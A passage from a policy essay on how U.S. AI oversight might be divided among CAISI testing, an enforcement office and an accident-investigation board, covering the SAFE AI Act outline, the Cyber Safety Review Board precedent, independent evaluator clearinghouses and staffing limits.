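A combined design could keep CAISI's testing in Commerce and give another office the power to fine companies or stop a model. Developers would then have less to fear from showing CAISI an unfinished model. The weakness of this arrangement showed in June, when no law required Lutnick to get a written finding from CAISI. Congress could require one, with a short grace period in an emergency. But if a CAISI finding could lead to a shutdown, developers would start treating its testers as investigators, and separation would lose much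 of its benefit.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026, while they were still asking experts for advice on the text. The act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could also stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promised due process for companies and said that states could adopt stronger protections.

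The emergency power depends on whether a danger is serious and immediate, and people can disagree completely about that. Officials could have said in June that Fable met this standard, and Anthropic would have said that it fell far short. When the sponsors announced the outline, they did not name the official who would decide. If they choose the commerce secretary, the act could allow a repeat of the June decision on firmer legal ground, unless it also requires evidence from testers and a quick appeal. Leaving states free to go further also has a drawback, because each state that created its own power to stop a model would add another possible veto.

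The case for a separate body is probably strongest for accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot write rules or fine anyone. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the 1970s because its investigators often had to criticise the department's regulators. The transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. A similar board for AI could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face without having to defend any earlier decision to approve the model.

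The United States has already tried a weaker version for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. In 2024 the board published a severe report on how Chinese hackers had broken into officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board had no power to demand documents, and some of its members worked for other technology companies. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone networks.

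A statute could give an AI board more protection and the power to demand evidence, but it couldn't easily make investigations fast. Crash investigations often take more than a year, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. The transportation board partly solves this by publishing preliminary facts within about a month, and an AI board could do the same. Its full investigations would still be useful if the cause was poor security or management, which can outlast any one model.

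Private evaluators could do some of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding. This would improve on the December pledges, under which each developer picks its own auditor. But an evaluator with a clearinghouse contract may hope to get its next one directly from a developer, which could weaken its independence. Private evaluators would also need security clearances to test for some of the most serious risks.

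These bodies would still need a coordinator, perhaps an official like the National Cyber Director. The coordinator could gradually take over their decisions, because companies and departments would learn that calling the White House gets a faster answer than applying formally. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the body with the legal power to issue an order to sign and explain it, even when the coordinator asked for it.

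There may not be enough specialists to staff several bodies. If Congress divided CAISI's 30 or so staff equally between a testing body, an enforcement office and an accident board, each would have about ten people, and one resignation would remove a tenth of its staff. Keeping the testers together and lending them to the other two would be more practical. But the accident board would then need to exclude anyone who had tested the model under investigation, and in a group that small, that might be nearly everyone who understood the model.
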